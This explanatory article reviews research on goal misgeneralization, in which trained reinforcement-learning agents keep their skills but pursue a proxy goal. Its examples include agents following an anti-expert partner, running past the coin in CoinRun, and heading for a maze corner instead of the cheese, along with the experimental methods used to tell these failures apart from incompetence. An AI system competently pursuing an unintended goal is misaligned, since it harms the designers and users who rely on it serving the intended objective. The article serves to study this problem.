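# Behavioral tests that tell incompetence from competent pursuit of a proxy goal

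## Two ways a trained agent can fail in a new environment

In goal misgeneralization, a trained machine learning system keeps its skills in a new environment but applies them to something other than what its designers rewarded. Researchers distinguish this from capability failure, in which the system no longer acts competently toward anything. Both can produce the same low score, so a low score alone doesn't show which has occurred. Much of the experimental work on this question uses reinforcement learning agents in video games, mazes and simulated landscapes, because experimenters can change one feature of these worlds and watch how the agent's behavior changes.

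### Agents, rewards and levels

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, such as the image on a game screen, and takes an action, such as a step to the left. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. This rule is usually computed by a neural network and determined by the network's numerical parameters. After each action, the environment returns a reward, a number set by a formula the designers wrote, such as 10 for touching a coin and 0 for everything else. An episode is one run from a starting position to an end point. Over many episodes, the training method adjusts the parameters to raise the total reward.

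Many training methods use two learned parts, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which chooses the actions. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come from a given situation, and the training method uses those estimates to correct the actor.

An agent that sees the same maze in every episode can succeed by memorizing a list of moves. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) note in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents tend to do this when their training environment lacks variety. Designers therefore use a program to generate new versions of the environment, with different walls, obstacles or starting points. Each version, such as a single maze layout, is called a level. An agent that does well on levels it has never seen has learned something more general than a fixed list of moves.

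New levels from the same generator still resemble the old ones. Distribution shift is harder because the levels or observations at test time differ systematically from those in training. For example, the walls may have another color, or an object that always stood in one corner may now stand anywhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes why good training results give no assurance here. Write f_θ for the policy that a network computes with parameters θ, and s(f_θ, D_train) for its score on the training data. Two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, may both score well on D_train and still act differently on the test data D_test. Which of them training finds depends on the training method's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to reach some solutions before others, and on chance factors such as the network's random initialization.

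θ₁ and θ₂ can differ in the goal their behavior serves. The intended goal is the one the designers rewarded in training and want the agent to achieve. A proxy goal is a different goal that required nearly the same behavior in training but requires different behavior in some new environments.

### The colored-spheres experiment

Shah and colleagues show both failures in a single agent, which another DeepMind group had built for a different purpose. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the Cultural General Intelligence Team (2022) wanted an agent that could pick up a skill by watching someone else and then use it alone. The agent moves through a simulated landscape, 16 to 37 meters on a side, with bumpy ground, obstacles and a handful of colored spheres. It has to visit the spheres in a cyclic order that the program draws at random for each episode. The first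 sphere it enters always earns +1, and so does each correct next sphere. Entering a wrong one earns −1, and the agent must then continue as though that sphere had been its first. Going straight back into the sphere it just left earns nothing. The reverse of the drawn order also counts as correct, so with n spheres a random guess at the order is right with probability 2/(n−1)!, or 1 in 12 for five spheres.

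The agent does not observe the order. It can experiment, losing a point for each mistake, or watch its partner, a scripted "expert" bot that has the right order built in. The agent perceives the world through a 14-by-14 grid of simulated laser rays, which detect the type and distance of each object they hit and, for spheres, the color. It also observes the rewards it has received. During training the bot vanished and returned at random moments, so an agent that could remember the route kept earning points while alone. The designers trained the network to predict where the bot was, as an aid to learning, but gave no reward for following it.

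The agent nevertheless learned to follow the expert, and learned it well. In one test of 1,000 trials, the expert demonstrated one of two equally rewarding directions around the cycle. Every correct cycle the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown.

To produce a capability failure, Shah and colleagues flipped the agent's observation vertically at test time, leaving the spheres, obstacles and rewards unchanged. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing an observer could call coherent. Since the flip changes only the network's input, this may well be a perceptual failure, a capability failure that occurs because the agent misses or misreads something in its observation. The network's parameters could still encode the ability to walk and jump, even though the agent can't use it when the observation is flipped.

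To produce goal misgeneralization, the experiment left the agent's observations intact but replaced its expert partner with an "anti-expert", a bot that always walks to an incorrect next sphere. The partner also no longer vanished. The agent was run in worlds of 32 by 32 meters with obstacles and five spheres, using 100 random seeds for each kind of partner: expert, anti-expert and a bot that acts at random. With the anti-expert, the agent still steered around the obstacles, but it followed its partner from one wrong sphere to the next. An agent that stands still or acts at random usually scores 0 or 1, while this agent scored far below zero because it was skilled at following its partner.

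The agent could have noticed that the route was wrong, because its observations included its past rewards. Shah and colleagues describe the intended behavior as following the bot to the first two spheres, registering the lost point, and then trying other orders. The original team had already recorded something similar. When their bot walked correctly for 900 steps and incorrectly afterwards, the agent kept following. When the bot showed a wrong route for half the episode and then disappeared, the agent kept walking the wrong route by itself. These are plots of single episodes, so they give no rate. But since the agent repeated the bad route alone, it was not merely drawn to a moving object nearby. "Reproduce the route that the bot demonstrated" describes the proxy goal better than "stay close to the bot".

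### Capable of a task, consistent with a goal

The difference between the flipped view and the bad partner is easy to see on video. Shah and colleagues also try to define it for any learning system, using two terms.

A model is *capable* of a task X in a setting Y if someone can tune it to do X well in Y quickly, compared with training a new model on X from scratch. Tuning could mean training the model a little further on a small amount of data or, for a language model, writing a better prompt. A model's behavior is *consistent with a goal* of doing X in Y if the model already does X well in Y without tuning. The model is then also capable of X in Y, but it can have other capabilities that it does not display. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional and hope for a better one.

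Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, a model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behavior is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other goal. This definition does not require the network to represent a goal or have anything like a desire. Behavior can be consistent with several goals at once, and in training it always is, because the intended goal and the proxy goal call for the same actions there.

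A toy case from the same paper makes the terms exact. An assistant books flights for a user, Alice. It gives each flight the total

θ_cost × cost + θ_stops × stops + θ_night × night,

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 for a day flight, and it books the flight with the highest total. Alice's own weights are (−1, −5, −3): she dislikes paying, dislikes night flights and dislikes stops most of all. In each of the two training examples she took a non-stop night flight, and every flight she turned down had a stop. The weights (1, −5, 2) reproduce both choices, because the heavy penalty on stops settles them. They also favor expensive night flights, and in the test example an assistant with these weights books the flight that Alice would like least.

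Suppose quick tuning means setting the three weights by hand. The assistant is then capable of serving Alice, with weights (−1, −5, −3), and of finding the most expensive flight, with (1, 0, 0). It is not capable of finding the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because none of its three features carries that information. Its behavior at test time is consistent with the weights (1, −5, 2) and inconsistent with Alice's, so this is goal misgeneralization in the full sense. A neural network's goal can't be chosen by setting a few weights by hand, so for a network the definition of capability depends heavily on the word "quickly", which it leaves unexplained.

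For choosing examples, Shah and colleagues use a more practical list of three requirements:

- Bad behavior: the model behaves well in the training setting and badly in the new one, before any further training.
- Retained skill: it has clear capabilities that an observer can still see in the new setting.
- An attributable goal: there is some non-trivial task on which its behavior in the new setting scores close to the best possible.

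The agent beside the anti-expert meets all the requirements, because it loses points, still crosses difficult terrain, and copies its partner almost perfectly. The agent with the flipped view meets only the requirement of bad behavior. It could also be described as perfect at standing near the top of the map, but the word "non-trivial" in the list is there to exclude such goals. Someone who invents a goal after watching the behavior can always find one that fits. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) had made this point in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* with the example of a bottle cap, which flawlessly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Shah and colleagues do not say where triviality ends, so classifying an agent that fails in some orderly-looking way requires judgment.

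### The extra condition

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization more loosely. In their account, it occurs when an agent gets low reward in a new environment because it continues to act capably while appearing to optimize a different reward. (They also have a formal version, which compares how well goal-directed and undirected models explain the agent's path.) Unlike Shah and colleagues, they do not ask whether the agent could still achieve the intended goal. Shah and colleagues ask this because they would call the failure one of capability if the model could not pursue that goal in the new setting.

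A thought experiment from Hubinger and colleagues, with one added detail, shows how the two definitions differ. An agent learns to reach doors in a maze, and in training all the doors are red. At test time the doors are blue, and the maze also contains red objects that are not doors. Suppose the agent goes efficiently to the red objects. Suppose also, and this is the added detail, that its network discards blue so thoroughly that no short retraining could get it to find a blue door. By Langosco and colleagues' definition this is still goal misgeneralization, since the agent is competently reaching red things. Shah and colleagues would have to classify it as a capability failure.

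Dropping the condition makes experiments much easier, because the experimenter needs only to observe the agent's behavior in the new levels, without retraining it or deciding what counts as "quick". But the diagnosis then gives less information about the cause. Under the stricter definition, it implies that the agent still has the skill for the intended task and that training has to redirect it. Under the looser one, the engineer cannot tell from the label whether the agent also needs to learn something it cannot yet do.

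The spheres agent is an awkward case because, when it is with an anti-expert, it can achieve the intended goal only by finding the order through trial and error. The Cultural General Intelligence Team reports that the agent cannot solve the task when no bot is present. Shah and colleagues list crossing the environment and imitating another agent as its capabilities, but not working out an order by trial and error, and they report no attempt to tune the agent to do so.

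There is indirect evidence that such tuning would work. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, the journal version of the original study, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) trained an agent of nearly the same design in a small, empty world with four spheres. It learned first to follow the bot, then to remember the route, and finally to find the order without the bot by testing guesses. An agent trained without a partner learned to avoid the spheres. So learning to follow seems to help an agent learn to experiment, and a follower should learn this sooner than an untrained network would, which is what Shah and colleagues mean by "capable". This evidence is limited because the world in that study was so simple. Also, the agent that Shah and colleagues tested was trained on tasks of increasing difficulty, and when the original team tried that kind of training in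 a simpler experiment, the agent no longer learned to solve the task alone. The case clearly fits the looser definition and probably fits the stricter one, but nobody has run the test that would settle whether it fits the stricter one.

It takes less argument to show that another of Shah and colleagues' examples, Monster Gridworld, meets the condition. An agent on a 14-by-14 grid earns +1 for each apple and loses a point when one of five monsters catches it without a shield. Shields earn nothing in themselves. They trained one agent in 25-step episodes, during which monsters are almost always around and shields are worth having, then tested it for 200 steps. After the first 25 steps, trained agents have often destroyed all the monsters, but this one kept gathering shields. Over the test episodes it took more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. It did collect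 apples throughout, so its ability to collect them is not in doubt, only the priority it gave them. The example also shows that goal misgeneralization can be a matter of degree, since the agent's behavior lay somewhere between "always prefer shields" and the intended "prefer shields while there are monsters".

### Why the diagnosis matters

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that the two failures respond differently to the same repair in an agent that plans its actions with two learned models. A transition model, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action. A reward model, p(r_t | s_t), predicts how much reward a state brings. The agent uses the transition model to predict where various sequences of actions would lead and the reward model to predict the total reward of each,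 then carries out the sequence with the highest total.

Suppose an engineer improves only the agent's transition model, which predicts the effects of its actions. If the agent was failing in the new environment because those predictions were wrong, it will now fail less. But if its reward model has a systematic bias, such as rating red objects highly where it should rate doors highly, better predictions will take it to red objects more reliably and by shorter routes, and its performance on the intended goal can get worse. An engineer who mistakes the biased reward model for poor prediction could therefore respond to a low score by adding capability and lower the score further.

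Ngo and colleagues say only that this "could" happen, and they support the claim by reasoning about how such an agent works, not with an experiment. Most agents in the experimental literature, including the spheres agent, also have no separate reward model that someone could inspect or leave untouched, so the argument applies to them only by analogy. The analogy fits the spheres agent fairly well, because beside an anti-expert, an agent that runs faster and jumps better reaches more wrong spheres per episode and loses more points.

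The choice of new training data also depends on the diagnosis. For the agent that follows anti-experts, Shah and colleagues relay the original team's suggestion to train with a wider range of partners, so that following is sometimes not rewarded. More varied partners would presumably not help an agent that cannot interpret a flipped observation. In Monster Gridworld, Shah and colleagues tested the corresponding remedy, longer training episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which include stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

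The two failures also differ in how much harm they can do. Langosco and colleagues argue that a capability failure risks only accidents from incompetence, while an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. The spheres experiment is a small example, in which the incompetent agent scored near zero and the competent one scored far below zero. This comparison holds for that scoring rule but not in general, because an incompetent agent can do as much damage as a competent one in an environment where one wrong step is ruinous.

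### Earlier statements of the distinction

The distinction predates the experiments. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano separated "benign" failures, in which a system handles a new situation badly, from "malign" failures, in which it competently pursues an unintended goal. He did not think the line was always sharp.

In June 2019, Hubinger and colleagues applied the idea to mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that themselves search through possible actions or plans for those that score high on some internal objective. They wrote that such a model might carry its capabilities into a new environment while its objective fails to carry over. They illustrated this with the red-door maze and added in a footnote that the agent might instead fail to generalize at all. Shah and colleagues and Langosco and colleagues later kept the distinction but dropped the assumption of internal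 search, which behavior alone cannot establish.

*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, August 2019), a short note from the same collaboration, proposed treating robustness as two quantities instead of one. The first is how well an agent's capabilities hold up in a new environment, and the second is how well its objective still matches the intended one. On this view, more robustness is not always better. Mikulik suggests that, for some systems, people might prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. He connects these two failures to Christiano's benign and malign failures, and admits that there was no obvious way to measure the two quantities separately.

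Readers of the note criticized that weakness in the comments. A robot whose planning is too weak for a hard problem may get stuck in a corner. An observer who assumes it plans perfectly and infers its reward from its behavior will conclude that it likes corners, mistaking incompetence for a strange goal. For this reason, one commenter doubted that capabilities and objectives can be separated at all. Another replied that this is a problem only for someone who observes the behavior and makes no further assumptions, and that in practice people can also run experiments on the system and see what changes.

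## Experiments that move the goal object

In one such experiment, researchers move the object that the agent was rewarded for reaching and watch where the agent goes. Suppose a simulated mouse learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-left corner. It may have learned to go to the cheese or to go to the corner, and its training score would be the same either way. Once the cheese is somewhere else, the two goals usually require different routes.

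A test level is informative only if the intended goal and the proxy goal require different behavior in it, and moving the cheese doesn't guarantee that. Experimenters therefore need a way to identify such levels before they interpret what an agent did in them.

### Levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, sort levels by how well a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly would do at the intended goal. The return of a policy π in a level ℓ is the total reward it earns there on average, with later rewards counting for less. A reward of 1 at step d adds γ^(d−1) to the return, where γ is slightly below 1. V_int(π, ℓ) is the return under the intended goal, and V_proxy(π, ℓ) is the return under the proxy goal. "argmax" stands for the set of policies that maximize a quantity.

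A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal:

argmax_π V_proxy(π, ℓ) ⊆ argmax_π V_int(π, ℓ).

A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return for the intended goal:

V_int(π, ℓ) < max_π′ V_int(π′, ℓ) − C for some π in argmax_π V_proxy(π, ℓ).

With C = 0, every level belongs to exactly one of these classes. A larger C leaves out levels in which the penalty for pursuing the proxy goal is small.

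Moving the cheese can fail to separate the goals. Suppose a corridor has eight squares, numbered 0 to 7, with the corner at square 0. The mouse starts on square 7, and the experimenter has moved the cheese from the corner to square 3. Let γ be 0.9, and let the episode continue after the mouse eats the cheese. The best policy for reaching the corner is to take seven steps left, which earns 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, under the proxy goal. The mouse lands on the cheese on its fourth step, so the same policy earns 0.9³, or about 0.73, under the intended goal, and no policy can do better. The level is therefore non-distinguishing, and an experimenter who tested a corner-seeking mouse here would see it eat the cheese and might wrongly credit it with the intended goal.

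If the cheese is moved to a one-square dead end off square 3, a cheese-seeking mouse reaches it in five steps and earns 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A corner-seeking mouse walks past the opening and earns nothing under the intended goal, so the level is C-distinguishing for any C up to 0.65.

The rule for ending an episode also matters. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, eating the cheese ends the episode, so with the cheese on square 3 of the plain corridor, no policy can reach the corner. Every policy then earns 0 under the proxy goal, and all of them tie for best, including one that stands still and never eats. This makes the level distinguishing by the definition, even though a mouse that had learned to head for the corner would still run straight into the cheese. The paper's full term, "possibly proxy C-distinguishing", allows for this, because the best proxy policy that fails at the intended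 goal may not be the one the agent learned.

Open spaces cause a similar problem. In an empty room of three by three squares, a mouse in the bottom-right corner has six shortest routes to the top-left corner, and four of them cross the center. If the cheese is in the center and a corner-seeking mouse picks one of the six routes at random, it eats the cheese two times out of three. The level is distinguishing, but a high success rate means little until the experimenter compares it with the ignoring baseline, which is how often an agent that ignores an object touches it by accident.

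### The coin in CoinRun

The best-known experiment of this kind uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents handle levels they haven't seen. The character starts at the far left of each level and the coin is at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles between them that kill the character on contact. The only reward comes from getting the coin. A level ends when the character dies, gets the coin or uses up its 1,000 steps. Because the coin is always at the far right, "get the coin" and "go right" require the same actions.

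Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on levels where the coin was at a random reachable spot. The agents generally went past the coin to the end of the level, and still handled the obstacles well. This behavior fits both "go right" and "go to the end wall", but a further test, with a wall that the character could pass through, favored "go right".

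They then trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. Doing this in just 2% of the levels, or about 2,000 of 100,000, sharply reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. These agents had already met levels like the test levels, so their success isn't evidence about how agents behave in a wholly new situation. But it shows that the same network and training method can produce an agent that goes to the coin wherever it is, so the original agents' failure wasn't due to the network being unable to learn the task. This leaves open whether a little extra training would have redirected those same agents, as Shah and colleagues' stricter definition of goal misgeneralization requires.

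Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with another training algorithm and a network with memory, which Langosco and colleagues' network lacks. They varied how far from the end the coin could lie, in steps of 10% of the level's length, and averaged the results over ten training runs with 1,000 test episodes each. Agents trained with the coin always at the end did badly when it lay elsewhere. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level collected coins anywhere in the level. In the original study, a few coins far from the end were also enough to change the learned goal.

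### Deaths on the test levels

Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure. In a capability failure, the character died or got stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end of the level, while in a goal failure it missed the coin but reached the end. They counted capability failures only on the training levels and goal failures only on the test levels, so a death on a test level was not counted as either.

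Suppose an agent dies in 5% of training levels but in 30% of test levels, because a coin in an unfamiliar place disrupts its play. The published rate of capability failure would be 5%, and readers couldn't work out from that and the rate of goal failure how often the agent had lost its competence on the test levels. The goal failures would still be informative, since a run counts as one only if the character survives the whole test level. A large loss of competence seems unlikely, because moving the coin leaves the obstacles where they were, but Langosco and colleagues could have checked by counting deaths and stalls in the test runs they already had.

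### Coins collected by accident

An agent that runs to the right will often hit a coin in its way, even if it ignores the coin. To estimate how often this happens, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level misgeneralized less often than this baseline implies, so they may not have ignored the coin entirely.

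Deaths could also explain why the baseline exceeds the agents' rate of goal failure. A run counts as a goal failure only if the character reaches the end. If the baseline counts every run without a coin as a miss, including those in which the character dies, it will exceed the agents' rate even when the coin has no effect on them. Langosco and colleagues don't say whether the baseline includes deaths.

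Shah and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by changing only whether the coin was visible, while keeping the agent's skill and the scoring rule the same. Their original agent earned nearly the same reward on levels with an invisible coin as on levels with a visible one, so that agent, at least, collected nearly all of its coins by accident.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in *CoinRun* following Langosco and colleagues' procedure and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent took the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline program that chose at random between moving right, jumping to the right, and moving down and to the right took it in 55.50%. Chance would rarely produce a gap of even one percentage point over so many levels, so the 3.63-point difference needs another explanation.

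Armstrong and colleagues think that skill could explain the trained agent's advantage over the random program, because the agent avoids monsters and lava and a character that lives longer passes more coins. They also show a level in which the agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin is visible behind it. One level can't rule out that the coin has a weak influence, and an equally skilled agent that couldn't see the coin would have been a better baseline than a random program. Their success rate also differs quite a bit from Langosco and colleagues' result. They attribute this to a different baseline, and one of that study's authors confirmed it.

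Armstrong and colleagues also tested ACE, a proprietary method that derives two candidate reward functions from unlabeled images of the test levels. A person picks the correct one, and the agent trains with it on the test levels for 100,000 steps. This agent took the coin in 71.70% of levels. The ordinary agent's 59.13% is near the bottom of the range from 55.50%, for accidental contact, to about 72%, for an agent that heads for the coin. Without that range, it could be mistaken for partial success. The top of the range is approximate because Armstrong and colleagues don't report how well an agent does after training with the true reward on levels with moved coins. Two of the paper's five authors also worked for Aligned AI, a company with an interest in showing that the ordinary agent falls short.

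The coin may have had a small effect on Langosco and colleagues' agents, and it had almost no effect on Shah and colleagues' agents. Both results are compatible with goal misgeneralization, which can occur even when the intended goal has some influence on an agent's behavior.

### The cheese in the maze

Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test in a maze game from Procgen, the suite of generated games they also took CoinRun from. In the original game, the cheese lies at a random spot. They fixed it in the upper right corner for training, then placed it randomly again for testing. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner.

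Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around that corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere. But agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because "go to the corner" was no longer a perfect guide to the cheese in training.

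A likely reason is that keeping the cheese in a small region near the corner rules out only the simplest proxy goal, "go to the corner". If the cheese lies three squares from the corner, a mouse that goes to the corner and stays there earns nothing. A mouse that goes toward the corner and then looks for cheese nearby loses only a few steps, but it will still go the wrong way when the cheese lies at the other end of the maze. Experimenters can use a level to distinguish only between the goals they have in mind.

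A second maze experiment changes the goal object's appearance instead of its location. The agent has to choose between an object of the familiar color and one of the familiar shape.

### Keys and chests

In the coin and cheese environments, a proxy predicted the reward perfectly during training. In Langosco and colleagues' third environment, which follows a proposal by the researcher Matthew Barnett, the proxy predicts the reward less reliably. The agent moves through a maze with keys and chests. It picks up any key it touches, and touching a chest while carrying a key opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns a reward.

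In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. Every key could open a chest, so an agent that concentrated on finding keys did well. For the test, Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, so half of the keys were useless. The agent made detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. The detours earned no extra reward and lowered its discounted return by delaying the last reward.

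This experiment changes how useful the proxy is rather than moving a single object. The two goals lead to different behavior only after the agent has enough keys for the remaining chests. Until then, fetching another key is sensible under either goal. The diagnosis therefore depends on detours late in the episode, which Langosco and colleagues describe without reporting how often they occur. They describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, which is vaguer than "go right". Comparing the agent with two scripted agents, one built to gather keys and the other to open chests as fast as possible, would show how closely its behavior matches each.

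Some of the agent's errors may be at least partly perceptual. The game displays collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those icons, apparently mistaking them for keys in the maze, while chests remained unopened. This behavior also fits the goal of collecting keys, since an agent that was after chests would have had no reason to chase a key icon once it carried enough keys.

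### How many distinguishing levels training needs

In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of training levels was enough to change the agent's goal, and this was the smallest nonzero share that Langosco and colleagues tried. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested smaller shares in three grid worlds modeled on the maze and keys-and-chests environments. In each, a mouse moves for at most 128 steps on a 13-by-13 grid with walls on about a quarter of the squares. They wrote one program that generates non-distinguishing levels and another that generates mostly distinguishing ones. The second program supplied a share α of the training levels, ranging from 0.00001 to 0.1. They also trained agents with α = 0 and α = 1 for comparison, and tested every agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

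| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

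The labels are approximate. In the corner maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues count a level as distinguishing whenever the cheese is not in the corner, even though walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 7% of the levels the second program generates. Every policy earns zero in those levels, so they can't separate the goals, and no agent can get a perfect score on the test. The best score to expect is that of the agents with α = 1. In keys and chests, all ten keys may lie along the shortest route between the chests, and then a mouse that collects every key loses nothing, much like the mouse in the corridor. The mouse can open at most three chests in either kind of level, so reversing the numbers of keys and chests does not by itself change how many rewards it can collect.

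A small α can leave the proxy goal in place because pursuing that goal reduces the average training return very little. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly everywhere. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on distinguishing levels, which make up a share α of training, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops at some policy within ε of the best average return, and α is no larger than ε, it could stop at this one. If a share β of the levels after deployment is C-distinguishing, the policy's average return can then fall more than β × C short of the best. With α = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.5, it loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.5 afterwards. This argument shows that goal misgeneralization is possible, but not how likely training is to produce it.

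In the experiments, ordinary training, which draws levels from the fixed mixture, did produce misgeneralization. Agents misgeneralized until α reached about 10% in the corner maze and in keys and chests, and about 1% with the cheese and the dish. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' training settings work out to roughly 1.6 million levels per agent in the corner maze, so an agent trained at α = 0.01 saw more than 15,000 levels with the cheese placed at random and still misgeneralized.

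Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked competence on the distinguishing levels themselves, which the CoinRun failure counts did not measure. As the agents' score under the intended goal fell, the same behavior scored higher under the proxy goal, so the agents could still navigate these mazes. They also did well on non-distinguishing levels, except in keys and chests at α = 1, where they had never trained on levels with few keys.

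The thresholds depend heavily on the details of the setup, so designers can't simply apply them elsewhere. In the dish experiment, the network receives its observation as a stack of grids, each of which marks where one kind of thing lies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues included the dish's grid six times and the cheese's grid once, to encourage the network to rely on the dish. When they included the dish's grid only once, agents from ordinary training were fairly robust even at small α, and extra copies made them much more prone to misgeneralize. Longer training also moved the threshold a little. At α = 0.001, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past 200 million steps, but at lower values of α, most of the misgeneralization remained even after 1.5 billion steps.

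The placement of the cheese matters too. In another version of the corner maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the cheese exactly in the corner in most training levels and, in the rest, moved it only within a square region around the corner. Ordinary training gave low scores on the unrestricted test levels for every size of region. Langosco and colleagues had seen improvement as their region grew, but they placed the cheese at random within the region in every training level.

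### Training on the levels where the agent falls short

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training with methods that select levels by regret, which is the best possible return in a level minus the agent's return. A corner-seeking mouse has low regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when it is elsewhere. A program that stores high-regret levels and trains on them repeatedly will therefore present levels with the cheese outside the corner far more often than the original mixture does.

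One of their methods only replays levels that it has drawn from the mixture. Another also edits them, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, but leaves the cheese where it is. These edits can create more distinguishing levels from those already in the stock, but can't turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. They either estimated regret using the agent's best score ever in a level or used a program to calculate the best possible score exactly.

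In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods generalized correctly at α = 0.01, where ordinary training failed. The editing method with exact regret was highly robust in all three environments at every α above zero, down to 1 level in 100,000. At α = 0, it had no distinguishing levels to multiply, but it still worked when the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese or changed the numbers of keys and chests.

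Regret estimates were too low in the keys-and-chests environment. The maze has only three chests, so an agent seldom gets a high score by luck, and the best score on record, which the estimate relies on, falls short of the best possible score. With these estimates, the editing method did worse than ordinary training. The exact calculation avoids the problem by comparing 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests, which is feasible on a small grid but rarely elsewhere.

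These comparisons strengthen the case that the original agents failed because of the goal they had learned. The agents had the same network design and were tested on the same levels, but whether they reached the cheese or went to the corner depended on how often the cheese had been away from the corner in training. As in CoinRun, it is still unknown how quickly an agent that already heads for the corner could change.

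### Success by cheese position

An average score doesn't show where an agent succeeds. A mouse that reaches the cheese in half of the test levels might succeed half the time at every cheese position, or every time at half of the positions. To tell these cases apart in the corner maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 122 levels with the same layout and starting point but a different cheese position in each. They ran each agent for 512 steps in every level and colored each square of the maze by the average return when the cheese was there.

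An agent that ignored the cheese would score only on squares along its route to the corner. On the published maps, the area of success generally grows as α rises and as the training method becomes more advanced. The change is therefore gradual. Some agents go to the cheese from certain positions but miss it from others, and a single label for the whole agent would hide this.

Even some of the better agents had blind spots, isolated positions where they failed to get the cheese. The color of a square doesn't show whether the mouse went to the corner instead, which would suggest the proxy goal, or got lost, which would be a capability failure confined to a few levels. Distinguishing the two would require the mouse's path. The maps cover only one wall layout and one of the eight training runs for each method and share, so another run might have blind spots elsewhere.

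## Experiments that change what the goal object looks like

An agent that has learned to reach a yellow line may be responding to its color, its shape or both. The difference doesn't matter in training, because the goal object always has both features. To find out which feature guides the agent, experimenters can run a cue-conflict test, in which they put the trained agent in levels with two new objects that each share only one feature with the original. If the agent goes to a yellow gem instead of a red line, it is apparently following color rather than shape.

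The design comes from developmental psychology. A researcher shows a child an unfamiliar object, gives it a made-up name and asks which other objects have the same name. Children tend to pick objects of the same shape over objects of the same color, size or texture, a tendency called the shape bias. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) adapted the test to a network trained to classify photographs. One trial used pictures of a silver tuning fork, a black tuning fork and a silver guitar capo, and recorded whether the network's internal features placed the black fork or the capo closer to the silver fork. The network matched by shape in 68% of trials with photographs from a psychology dataset and in 97% with pictures from the web.

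When experimenters move the cheese in a maze, the mouse can still go to it. In a cue-conflict test, the object that the designers rewarded, a yellow line, is replaced by a yellow gem and a red line. The test therefore shows which feature the agent follows, but not whether following it is a mistake. An agent that competently goes to the gem has misgeneralized its goal if the designers wanted lines of any color, and one that competently goes to the red line has done so if they wanted yellow things.

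### The yellow line and the yellow gem

Langosco and colleagues ran the test in the maze game they had used for the cheese experiment. They replaced the cheese with a yellow diagonal line and put it at a random spot in every training level, so that the agent couldn't use location as a proxy. For the test, they replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, both placed at random. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), though it occasionally got stuck in a corner. With so few trials, sampling error alone could move that figure by about six percentage points either way.

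The 89% figure excludes levels in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. These levels occur because the maze-generating algorithm leaves only one route between any two squares. Langosco and colleagues don't mention excluding the opposite kind of level, in which the agent had to cross the gem to reach the red line. If they counted those as choices of the gem, the figure is somewhat too high.

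A bigger problem is that the agent often couldn't see the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek discovered this when they set out to reproduce the experiment (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). The game draws each level at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks the image to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In the largest mazes, which are 25 by 25 squares, each square is two or three pixels wide after shrinking. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking the image erased the line about 50% of the time and the gem about 20%. When the objects were still visible, they were one to four colored pixels.

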